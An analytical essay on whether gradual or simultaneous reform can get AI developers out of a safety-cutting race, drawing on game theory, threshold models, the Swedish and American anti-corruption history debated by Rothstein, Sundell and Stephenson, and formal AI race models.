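# Gradual or Simultaneous Reform as a Way out of Technology Races

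## What a social trap is, and what the two routes out of it are

A technology race is a competition in which developers gain from being ahead and are tempted to be less cautious to get there. Suppose companies A and B are building increasingly capable AI systems, and the managers of both would like another six months of safety testing before each release. If A takes the six months and B does not, B wins the customers and investors, perhaps for good, and the public is hardly safer, since B's less tested system is on the market anyway. The managers of each company reason this way about the other, so neither company waits, and both end up in a race they would have preferred to avoid.

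People in the industry describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on the automation of AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means letting capabilities grow only as fast as safety work and oversight can keep up.

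Competitors might get out of such a trap in two broad ways. Incremental reform proceeds in small steps, or with a few actors at a time, and each step comes before anyone has agreed on the whole reform. Simultaneous reform, which the literature on corruption calls a "big bang", requires enough actors to switch at once, or a rule that binds them all from the same date. Which route can work depends on what keeps the competitors in the trap.

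### Origins of the idea

A social trap is a situation in which each actor's sensible choice helps produce an outcome that all of them would make sacrifices to avoid, and which no one can get out of alone without unacceptable losses. John Platt, in *Social Traps* (1973), compared it to a fish trap, because people, organisations or whole societies set off in a direction that later proves unpleasant or lethal, and see no easy way to back out. He explained that people respond mostly to immediate rewards for themselves, so they may act in ways that bring greater harm later or harm the group.

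One volunteer is enough to end some of Platt's traps. A mattress falls off a car on a two-lane road, thousands of drivers queue to get around it, and nobody stops to drag it away, although any one of them could. On a common pasture, however, every owner gains by adding cows until the grass is gone, and one or two owners who keep their cows at home do not save it. A technology race looks more like the pasture, though the comparison is inexact when there are only two or three competitors and each accounts for a large share of the race.

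Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, applied the idea of a social trap to the superpowers. His model was the dollar auction, in which the two highest bidders both pay but only the higher one gets the dollar. A bidder who stands at 95 cents against a rival's $1 loses 95 cents if he quits, but only 5 cents if he raises to $1.05 and wins. Raising is worthwhile if his chance of winning exceeds the extra bid divided by the prize, here 10 per cent. His rival then faces the same choice, and bidding usually runs well past a dollar. Costanza argued that arms treaties do not change these incentives, so they depend on each side trusting the other to act against its own short-run interest. He proposed a tax on weapons instead. In the auction, a tax of about 86 per cent on the $1.05 bid would make raising irrational even for a bidder certain to win, and he reported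 that taxing bids in this way stopped classroom auctions at any level. An auctioneer can impose such a tax, but Costanza conceded that nobody has that authority over nuclear powers. He suggested that a large group of other countries might impose it by threatening a trade boycott.

The political scientist Bo Rothstein looked instead for the cause in what people expect of each other. In *Social Traps and the Problem of Trust*, Rothstein (2005) describes a conversation in Moscow in 1997 with a senior official of the Russian tax administration, which was collecting about 24 per cent of the taxes due. (The Swedish authorities collected 98.7 per cent of what they billed.) The official said that most of his staff opposed the corruption around them but saw no point in being the only one to refuse bribes. He was sure that nearly all of them would stop if he could convince the majority that most of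 the others would. Rothstein (1998) had likewise argued in an earlier article that cooperation is pointless for anyone who does not trust the others to cooperate, because the common aim needs almost all of them. When the official asked how to make Moscow like Stockholm, Rothstein had no answer, but he later argued for sudden reform.

Costanza attributed social traps to the wrong rewards, while Rothstein attributed them to a lack of trust between people who had good reasons to cooperate. These diagnoses require different solutions.

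### Two games that look alike

The difference is easiest to see with numbers. A and B each choose between slowing and racing, and each gets a score for every outcome, with higher scores being better. A's score comes first in each cell. The scores are invented, and their order matters more than their exact values.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
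| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing therefore earns A one point more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which no actor can gain by changing its own choice alone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*), and it is the only one in the table.

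Heckathorn (1996) relates the two games by exchanging the two best payoffs. This exchange could happen for A if its managers came to value a slower race with a safe system more than a win with a badly tested one.

Assurance game:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best to slow if B slows and to race if B races. This gives two equilibria, a good one in which both slow and a bad one in which both race. Two companies can stay in the bad one for years even though neither wants to exploit the other. The game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms describes it as a tension between risk and mutual benefit.

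Whether A should slow depends on *p*, its estimate of the probability that B will slow. Slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should slow if *p* is above one half. If slowing alone were worth, for example, −2 instead of 0, A would have to be more than 75 per cent sure that B will slow. With many companies, the same reasoning gives a threshold, or tipping point. Once the number or share of companies that show restraint is above it, restraint becomes the better choice for the rest.

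Suppose next that a referee gets both companies to slow down at the same time and then leaves. In the assurance game they stay slow, because each can see that the other has slowed and neither gains by racing again. Platt describes a similar case in which outside adults helped delinquent children break a cycle of bad behaviour and scolding, and could then withdraw because the new pattern maintained itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, both companies soon start racing again, because racing still gives A one point more even if A trusts B completely. Moving together removes mistrust, but that doesn't solve the problem here because mistrust wasn't the reason they raced.

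It would help, then, to know which game AI developers are in, but it is surprisingly hard to tell from what they say. In both tables, both companies prefer joint slowing to joint racing, so one would expect the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* to write it in either game. The games differ in whether a company would slow down or keep racing after seeing its rival slow down. Plous (1993) raised the same question about the nuclear case, asking in the subtitle of *The Nuclear Arms Race* whether it was a prisoner's dilemma or a "perceptual dilemma". The two companies may also differ from each other, with one wanting to slow down if its rival does and the other wanting to win.

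Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, named five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and they fit the tables fairly well. Four concern the payoffs: large gains from cooperating together, small losses from cooperating alone, a small advantage from exploiting a cooperative rival, and heavy losses if everyone defects. The fifth, trust, is *p*. They also warned that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first, and cited research in which latecomers often do better. If that held for AI, the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma would be smaller and the problem less severe.

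### Changing the payoffs, or playing again

One way out of a prisoner's dilemma is to change the payoffs. If any company that races loses 2 points, A gets 2 instead of 4 by racing against a slow rival, and −1 instead of 1 by racing against a fast one. Slowing is then the better choice in both cases, and neither company needs to trust the other.

But the penalty has to reach both. If it reaches only A, A slows, B keeps racing, and the result moves from 1, 1 to 0, 4. Costanza saw this problem in Western peace movements, which put a penalty on weapons for only one bidder. He added that the penalized bidder may respond by valuing the prize more, so that raising the bid looks sensible again. A law that binds only one country's developers has the same weakness if their main rivals are abroad.

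Platt's usual remedy was a "superordinate authority", a body above the competitors that can issue licences and set limits, as fish and game commissions do. He thought such bodies might be easier to create among many competitors than among two or three, because a large group can more easily deal with one strong member's pleas for special treatment. If he was right, creating one might be harder in an industry with only a handful of leaders.

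The other route out is to repeat the game. Suppose companies A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a 50% chance of another round after each one, so that the game lasts two rounds on average. Each company either always races or follows a conditional plan, which is to slow until its rival races and then race in every later round. If both follow the conditional plan, each expects 3 a round, or 6 in total. If one always races and the other follows the conditional plan, the first gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5, while the other expects a total of 1. If both always race, each expects a total of 2.

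| | B slows conditionally | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows conditionally** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A always races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game. Repetition has replaced the problem of temptation with one of trust, so a joint switch to cooperation can now hold without outside enforcement. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* adds that repeated games tend to have several good equilibria that favour different players, and that a dispute over which to choose can end in mutual defection. For example, the leader of a race and its nearest pursuer might both want a slowdown but disagree about when it should start.

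Platt reported that his institute had run thousands of such games with student volunteers playing for real money. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs tended to settle into steady cooperation or steady conflict, and which one seemed to depend on the first few plays. He gave no figures, so this is his impression more than a result, but it is consistent with the table.

Repetition works only if another round is likely enough, each company can see what the other did, and there is no known last round. With the payoffs above, the chance of another round must be at least one in three. If the prize for racing against a slow rival rises from 4 to 10, the chance must be at least 78 per cent, because the gain from a single betrayal then offsets many rounds of punishment. In a known last round, both companies will race because neither has anything left to lose. That removes the reason to hold back in the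 round before, and so on back to the first. Askell and colleagues considered it speculative that AI development has a definite finishing line and thought it might be a perpetual race, which would favour repetition. They also cited work in which perpetual research races tend to become dominated by one leader. A company that expects to be that leader has less to fear from its rival's next move.

### Three questions inside one

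The question of whether reform should be gradual or sudden combines three separate questions: how large a step is, how many actors take it at the same time, and whether anyone enforces it. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Example | Size of step | Who moves at once | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company promises an extra month of tests before each release | Small | One | None |
| One company stops training its largest models | Large | One | None |
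| All leading companies sign the same testing pledge on one day | Small | All | None |
| A law covers every developer, with duties that grow over five years | Small, repeated | All | Fines |
| A treaty halts all training above a set size from one date | Large | All | Inspectors and sanctions |

The usual contrast between gradual and simultaneous reform is misleading because the phased law is both. It introduces its demands in stages but binds all the companies at once, so both camps could claim it. In a prisoner's dilemma it can work if the fine at each stage exceeds what a company would gain by ignoring that stage's duties. The joint pledge is also simultaneous, but it is a voluntary public promise that no outside body can enforce. By the reasoning above, it should hold in an assurance game and fail in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Platt gave a real example of this weakness in the international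 whaling body, which brought the competitors together but had no enforcement power and could not restrain the Russian and Japanese competition for the last whales.

If A alone pledges to slow, A is exposed. The pledge may still be worth making in the assurance game if it raises B's estimate of the chance that A will slow above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, if B believes the pledge, B can exploit it by continuing to race.

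Small steps also limit the loss from misplaced trust, because a company that gives up one month and gets nothing in return can stop there. Dividing a large concession into ten small ones creates the repeated play that a single grand bargain lacks. But some benefits may arrive only once the whole change is in place, so that each small step before then brings a loss and no gain. Platt believed that this happens in what he called nested traps, where several habits reinforce each other. One of his cases was violence in the American media, where he doubted that anything could work short of an authority able to change all the loops at the same time.

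A conditional commitment combines the gradual and simultaneous routes. It is a promise that takes effect only if named others make or keep the same promise. Companies can sign it one by one over a year, and none slows down until all have signed. At first, this removes the danger of slowing down alone. Whether the commitment holds afterward again depends on which game the signatories are in.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

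The sharpest statements of both answers come from research on corruption, which also includes cases in which whole administrations changed. But an administration has thousands of members who mostly cannot see each other's conduct, while an AI race has a few leaders who watch each other closely. Formal models show exactly what follows from a set of payoffs, but not whether any real company has those payoffs. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the payoffs. The experimenter can also vary one thing at a time, such as how many players switch together. However, the players are often students with little at stake.

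Past arms races and treaties had very high stakes. However, there were few of them, and money, technology and politics usually changed along with the rules, so it is hard to credit the outcome to any one of these. Companies' written commitments can be compared directly with their conduct. A broken promise is good evidence that a promise alone was too weak, and poor evidence about what the same company would have done if a binding rule had covered its rivals. The slowdowns of 2026 come closest to the case of A and B, because real developers gave up time while facing real competitors. But they are recent, and a company that pauses after an accident with its own systems may simply be protecting itself. Laws specify who must do what, from which date and under what penalty, but their effect on the pace of a race takes years to appear. A failed bill shows that its supporters lacked the votes and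 does not test whether the rule would have worked.

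## The dispute over sudden and gradual reform in the study of corruption

In 1997 Bo Rothstein had no answer for a Russian tax official who wanted Moscow to be more like Stockholm. He gave one in *Anti-corruption* (Rothstein 2011), which argued that a thoroughly corrupt society cannot reform itself by small steps and needs a "big bang". Other scholars dispute both his reading of Swedish history and his logic. The dispute over logic matters more for technology races, because the same reasoning would apply wherever people wait for each other to change.

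### Why small measures might fail

The argument begins with what officials expect of each other. Where nearly all of them take bribes, one who refuses loses income and changes very little, because the citizen must still pay the next official. Refusing can also be dangerous. *Anti-corruption reform* (Sundell 2016), a brief for the Swedish government's committee on development aid, cites research in which bribe offers sometimes came with a threat of violence.

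Many anti-corruption programmes rest on principal-agent theory, in which a principal, such as a government, wants honest work from its agents, the officials, but can't watch them closely enough. The remedy is then more auditing or higher fines. Persson, Rothstein and Teorell objected in *Why Anticorruption Reforms Fail* (2013), after interviews in Kenya and Uganda, that this remedy depends on the principal being honest. If ministers and police chiefs get a share of the bribes, nobody with the power to enforce the rules has a reason to do so. They concluded that systemic corruption is a collective action problem, in effect a social trap.

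Mauro (2004) describes a model in which a corrupt official is less likely to be reported to higher authorities when more of his colleagues are corrupt. Suppose that a bribe is worth $100 and the fine is $500. In a mostly honest office the chance of a report is 30 per cent, so the expected fine is $150 and the bribe isn't worth taking. In a mostly corrupt office the chance is 10 per cent, so the expected fine is $50 and the bribe is worth taking. Both patterns can therefore persist under the same law. If the government raises the fine to $600, the expected fine in the corrupt office rises only to $60, and nobody changes their behaviour.

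So far this shows only that small measures may be useless. Rothstein made the stronger claim that incremental policies of the principal-agent type are likely to make the problem worse. This could happen if a government set up a new inspectorate but recruited its staff from the same corrupt administration, since citizens would then have one more office to bribe.

Rothstein's remedy was a change large enough to alter what people expect of each other. By Sundell's account, he considered the large number of Swedish reforms crucial because together they established new rules of the game and a new idea of how officials should behave. In effect, he treated corruption as an assurance game, in which honesty is the better choice for those who expect it from others, and the big bang as the moment when everyone switches. The change need not target bribery itself. *Fighting Systemic Corruption* (Rothstein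 2018) borrows the military theorist Basil Liddell Hart's idea of the indirect approach and recommends policies that change the basic social contract, instead of relying only on incentives for corrupt actors.

### How sudden was the change in Sweden?

Sweden is Rothstein's main historical case. In the early nineteenth century, nobles dominated the top of its administration, many officials lived partly on fees they collected from the public, and some had paid for their posts. By the end of the century, most of this had disappeared or was disappearing. In *State Building and Capitalism*, Rothstein (1998) found that the transition began in the 1850s and that the 1870s were the key decade, if any single decade was. As Sundell notes, the same article also called 1840 to 1870 the key period of change, and in *Demokratins grundbult* (2023) Rothstein still placed a series of very important reforms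 in roughly those years.

His most instructive evidence is the trade in offices. Under what Swedes called the accord system, a civil servant who wanted promotion paid a more senior one to resign. The senior official used the money to buy his next post or to live on in retirement, since the state had no effective pension system until after 1810. This was a trap of its own, because anyone who had paid for a post needed his successor to pay him. Kings banned the practice several times in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but they set no penalties, out of concern for officials who had already paid, and the trade continued. Parliament rejected criminal penalties in its 1828–30 session.

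The state then changed its method in the 1830s and 1840s, setting up funds that compensated retiring officials for what they had paid and making their successors swear not to demand money from the next holder. The last order against the practice, issued in 1852, applied to county governors. The civil service kept the oath until 1886.

The failed royal bans were closer to a big bang than to small steps, because each demanded a large change from all its targets from one date. They failed because they left every official with the same reason to sell. The method that later worked was more gradual. It took decades, and it removed the loss that an honest official would have suffered. Enforcement and payoffs seem to have mattered more here than speed.

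Sundell, who worked at the same university as Rothstein, looked more closely at how Sweden paid and recruited its officials, and he doubts that there was a big bang. His first study concerned *sportler*, the small fees that officials charged for services and documents. Some had official rates, but once inflation made these obsolete, officials could charge more or less what they liked. Politicians knew the system was bad but kept it because the state could not raise enough tax to pay proper salaries, and because fees gave officials a reason to work when nobody could supervise them. Reformers therefore began by regulating the fees. The state abolished them only alongside large pay rises and, eventually, an income tax to finance those rises, and some courts still charged *sportler* in the 1940s.

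In the second study, Sundell measured nepotism from 1765 to 1970 by counting shared surnames. If officials in the same agency share surnames much more often than officials in different agencies, relatives are probably helping each other get jobs. He found significantly more of this than chance would produce in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and a decline during the nineteenth with no sharp break. One of the most important reforms came in 1756, when the government began choosing among applicants by years of service. He also found little evidence that the reforms were meant to reduce corruption. Nobles remained heavily overrepresented throughout, and Sundell thinks new rules were easier to pass when they suited the old elite.

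The surname evidence against Rothstein is weaker than it looks. Officials could stay in post for thirty years, so even if all hiring had become fair overnight in 1850, the share of relatives in an agency would have declined slowly as they retired. The fees are better evidence, because a government can abolish them at any time, and the Swedish government took about a century to do so. However, a few courts that lagged behind don't show how fast the rest of the administration changed.

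Rothstein's own account has also come to describe a more gradual change. In work published in 2015, he and Teorell added important changes in the courts that had begun by the 1820s. They also argued that losing a war was a precondition for breaking with systemic corruption, and counted the earlier legal changes among several further causes. A burst of reform that needed a military defeat and decades of legal change before it isn't very different from a gradual reform that sped up towards the end. Both sides accept most of the dates, but they disagree about whether thirty years of legislation in a process that lasted well over a century counts as sudden reform.

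Sundell accepts that big-bang reforms have worked elsewhere. After 2004, Georgia's new president Mikheil Saakashvili dismissed 15,000 police officers and 30,000 civil servants, raised salaries and had well-known suspects arrested in public. South Korea's Park Chung-hee, who took power in a coup in 1961, purged more than 35,000 civil servants and revived merit examinations, although corruption scandals continued. Singapore combined harsher punishments with a powerful anti-corruption agency and very high official pay. Sundell objects that each method depends on a strong and honest leader, when the original problem was a shortage of honest people in power. Kupatadze (2013), in *Moving away from corrupt equilibrium*, also treated escaping corruption and maintaining progress afterwards as separate problems.

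These cases show that a big bang can work. They can't show that nothing else does, and Rothstein's argument needs the second claim.

### Stephenson's reply

Matthew Stephenson of Harvard Law School disputes that claim. In *Corruption as a Self-Reinforcing Trap*, Stephenson (2020) accepts that people may have more reason to be corrupt when corruption is widespread, but denies that this makes a big bang necessary. He adds that this self-reinforcement may strengthen the case for sustained, cumulative small reforms, though he allows that there could be other reasons for a big bang. In the working-paper version, Stephenson (2019) more bluntly calls the opposing view "mistaken" and notes that corruption may in some cases limit itself.

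The feedback that keeps corruption going could also multiply the gains from a small reform. For example, if every two officials who become honest lead one more to do the same, a reform that directly persuades 10 officials brings in 5 more through them, then 2 or 3 through those 5, and so on, so the total approaches 20. If every ten who become honest brought in nine more, the same reform would eventually reach about 100. In general, if each person who becomes honest brings in *b* others on average, with *b* below 1, a reform that directly persuades *d* people eventually reaches *d*/(1 − *b*).

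This shows that a practice can reinforce itself without small reforms being useless. Claiming that they are useless requires evidence about how close people are to changing their minds. In the example of the fine, the rise from $500 to $600 had no effect because nobody was close to changing, so there was no first gain for the feedback to multiply. The feedback can also multiply losses, so a small scandal can do more harm than its direct damage.

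Stephenson's blog post *Can U.S. History Teach Us Anything Useful About the Fight Against Corruption* (2018) uses the United States as historical evidence, comparing its government before the 1870s with that of many developing countries today. Patronage was normal in the United States then, and bribery and vote-buying were common. By about 1940, the federal government and many states no longer had an entrenched culture of corruption. Stephenson found no period of a few years in which everything changed. Congress passed the Pendleton Act, a civil service reform, in 1883. States adopted the reforms of the Progressive Era at different times from the 1890s onwards, and the Knapp Commission reported on police corruption in New York only in the early 1970s.

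Stephenson admitted that he didn't know the history well enough to document it rigorously. He later studied it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. In *Taming Systemic Corruption*, Cuéllar and Stephenson (2022) focused on 1865 to 1941 and concluded that the American transition was "incremental, uneven, and slow", though a summary of the draft, *New Working Paper on Anticorruption Reform in U.S. History* (2020), acknowledged some important bursts of reform.

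One gradual success is enough to refute the claim that a big bang is always necessary, provided that the country was in a trap before the reforms. A defender of Rothstein could answer that slow national change may consist of many fast local changes. If one city replaced its whole political machine in 1905 and another did so in 1930, the country reformed gradually, but each city reformed all at once. The limited American evidence doesn't rule this out. If the defender is right, a joint move has to be large relative to the group of people who watch each other, which can be much smaller than the country.

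Stephenson also saw a political risk in believing in the big bang, because people who think only a sudden and complete reform can work will tend to put their hopes in a strong leader with few constraints. The American reformers were instead part of a movement that lasted for generations, with wins and losses at many levels of government.

### Ten developers and their thresholds

A simple model shows when each side is right. Suppose ten AI developers are considering a slower release schedule, and each will adopt it once a certain number of the others have. That number is the developer's threshold. A developer with threshold 0 slows down whatever the others do, and one with threshold 9 waits for all of them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter popularized such models in 1978 with the example of a crowd that might riot.

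If ten developers have thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, none of them slows down, because even the two most willing each wait for someone else. If the threshold of one of those two drops from 1 to 0, that developer slows down. The other developer with threshold 1 follows, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have slowed without needing an agreement.

With thresholds 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the first three developers slow down in turn. Then the process stops, because everyone else is waiting for at least five. A fourth developer who slows down alone will probably give up, because four is still too few. If two more slow down at the same time, the total reaches five and the rest follow one after another.

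| Thresholds | Average threshold | Developers that slow without a joint move |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 |

How many developers slow down depends on how the thresholds are spread out, and the average threshold is almost no guide. The developers in the last row are the most willing on average, yet none of them slows down. When *n* developers have slowed down, the process continues if more than *n* developers have thresholds of *n* or less. Otherwise it stops. In the third row it stops at three, because exactly three developers have thresholds of three or less.

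The spread of thresholds also determines how many developers have to move together. In the third row, two are enough to restart the process, but they take a small risk. If both have threshold 5, each sees only four others slowing at first and has to hope that the third developer with threshold 5 will follow. If all three move together, each immediately sees five others slowing, and none of them takes that risk. A conditional commitment among those three would therefore be enough for a group of ten. If all ten had thresholds of 9, a safe move would have to include everyone. Rothstein's argument requires this last situation, while the second row suits Stephenson's best.

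A chain of this kind is also fragile, because a single refusal early in the order can stop it. If the developer with threshold 2 in the second row never slows down, the process stops at two developers, because the next one is waiting for three. If the developer with threshold 9 refuses instead, the other nine still slow down.

In practice nobody knows these numbers. A company may not know even its own threshold, and may have reasons to overstate it. The first two rows differ only by one point for one developer, so two industries that look the same from outside could behave in opposite ways. For the same reason, a failed attempt at gradual reform is poor evidence that a slightly larger attempt would also have failed.

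### Why cumulative reform can look like failure

Suppose the ten thresholds are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9, and that a small reform each year, such as one that makes safety testing cheaper, lowers all of them by one. The lowest threshold is 2 after the first reform and 1 after the second, so nobody slows down in either year. After the third reform the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and all ten developers slow down. The number of developers slowing down goes from 0 in the first two years to 10 in the third, although the third reform was no bigger than the others.

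The example of the fine works the same way. If the government raises the fine by $100 a year from $500, the first five increases change nothing in the corrupt office, because the expected fine is still no more than the bribe. The sixth raises the fine to $1,100 and the expected fine to $110, and officials stop taking bribes. Once most of them are honest, the chance of a report rises to 30 per cent, and the original $500 fine would be enough to keep them honest.

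A sudden change in behaviour doesn't prove that the reform was sudden. In Sweden, for example, the long series of small changes that Sundell describes from 1756 onwards and the burst of reform that Rothstein describes after 1840 could be the early and late parts of the same process. Nobody has the yearly data on officials' expectations that would settle this.

This reasoning can excuse any reform that isn't working, because a useless programme also produces 0 in the first year and 0 in the second. Telling a useless programme from one that is making progress requires measuring the thresholds themselves, for example by checking whether companies are asking for weaker assurances about their rivals than they did a year ago.

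Each gain also has to last until the next one arrives. If thresholds drift back up by one every year, three reforms achieve nothing. I think Rothstein's case is strongest here, because in a bad equilibrium few people have a reason to defend a small improvement. Swedish agencies in the eighteenth century had educational requirements for recruits but were lax about enforcing them. Sundell, though a gradualist, warns that people who want to keep the status quo may subvert isolated reforms. Stephenson argues for *sustained* reforms, but whether anyone can sustain them depends on the particular country or industry and can't be deduced from the logic of feedback.

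### How far the comparison with technology races goes

The comparison holds in the most important respect, because a developer that expects its rivals to race has a reason to race, and by racing it confirms their expectation that it would. The problem of the honest principal also carries over, because a government that could restrain its developers may want them to win. Outsiders can also help sustain the trap. *Political Corruption Traps* (2016) criticizes earlier theories for concentrating on a fixed set of officials and politicians, and adds voters and newcomers to politics to the model. In a technology race, the counterparts would be customers, investors and new companies. If all ten developers slowed down, an eleventh with no interest in restraint could enter the market.

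Powerful actors make gradual reform difficult in both cases. The economist Mushtaq Khan welcomed the World Bank's 2017 World Development Report as "the incrementalist's manifesto" and argued that outside agencies should work on problems where reformers and powerful groups want the same thing. In *The 2017 World Development Report's Embrace of Anticorruption Incrementalism*, Finn Heinrich of Transparency International complained that the report had nothing to offer where the distribution of power had to change. By analogy, the leader of a race might readily accept shared testing standards, which would be only a small burden, but resist anything that would make it lose the lead.

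However, a race has far fewer participants than an administration, so a joint move is easier to arrange. Three companies can agree on one in a meeting, which 30,000 civil servants can't do. But each participant's refusal can also do more damage. A tax office still works reasonably well if one official in twenty takes bribes, whereas a single leading developer that keeps racing may deprive the others of most of the benefit they hoped to get from slowing down. Developers may therefore set their thresholds near the top of the range, where a joint move has to include almost everyone. The model also gives every developer equal weight, although the leader's decision probably matters more than that of the company in tenth place.

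The second difference is that a state had the power to carry out every reform described above. The Swedish treasury could compensate officials for the posts they had bought, and Georgia's president could dismiss the police. Within one country, a legislature could use similar powers over AI companies. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so a joint move would depend on each country's own interest in keeping to it.

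Finally, a race may have a deadline. Rothstein's big bang took about thirty years and the American reforms at least seventy, and no rival won permanently in the meantime in either case. In the second row of the table, if each developer needs six months to see what the others have done and follow, the tenth slows down four and a half years after the first. If someone can win a decisive lead within two years, only five of the ten will have slowed by then, and the first will have been at a disadvantage for the longest. A joint move would save that time, but only if the developers could negotiate it faster than they would have slowed down one after another.

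## Models of what keeps a race going

The threshold model took each developer's reluctance to slow down as given. Several formal models of AI races derive it from something more basic, such as the size of the prize or the number of rivals. Each model leaves out most of what the others include, so their conclusions sometimes conflict, and comparing them helps show which assumption a conclusion depends on.

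### Rivals, hostility and knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

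Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point adds 0.01/*µ* to its chance of winning, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. It also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the expected harm balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams make the race more dangerous because the gain from lowering safety stays the same, while each team is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster itself.

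How much safety a team chooses depends on what it knows about its rivals. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, again up to 1, because if it were any more cautious, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. The table applies these formulas with *µ* = 2, so that skill can make up to twice as much difference as precautions.

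| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model, and the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. The effect of the number of teams is less consistent. When skill matters more (*µ* = 4), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

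The result about knowledge does not necessarily count against the monitoring that repeated cooperation needs. The harmful knowledge is about who is ahead, while cooperation requires knowledge about conduct. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without revealing how good its model is, though in practice a test report often reveals both. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can interfere with the trust that an agreement needs.

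### The prize for being first

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond the human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. The main result is that when more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

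They also found that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each of two firms would lose 100, and that the firm that builds it gains 20 if there is no catastrophe. The builder's expected payoff is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. A firm that stays out while its rival builds AGI expects −30. If it enters and wins half the time, it expects −23, so it enters, although both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI.

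A worse catastrophe wouldn't change this choice. If each firm lost 1,000 instead of 100, staying out would be worth −300 and entering −293, so entering would still be better by 7. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same effect in a model of when to deploy AGI. The risk appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision, however large it is.

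The cancellation depends on the assumption that a firm's own entry does not raise the chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that a second competitor raises it from 30 to 35 per cent. With a loss of 100, entering is worth −28.5, still slightly better than staying out. With a loss of 1,000, entering is worth −343.5, and the firm stays out. Warnings about the scale of a disaster can therefore restrain a developer only if it believes its own conduct affects the odds.

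Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two causes of racing, the attraction of a prize and the neglect of shared danger. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff", the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, but each lab counts only its own share of the loss. The labs also compete for a prize, and each extra month of lead improves a lab's odds of winning it.

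Gan calculated how much a month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard to be worth accepting. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the reduction must be 0.25 per cent, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires 8.3 per cent, of which about 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the other labs' losses, and 7.5 from the prize. With *N* labs, the reduction a racing lab requires is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake.

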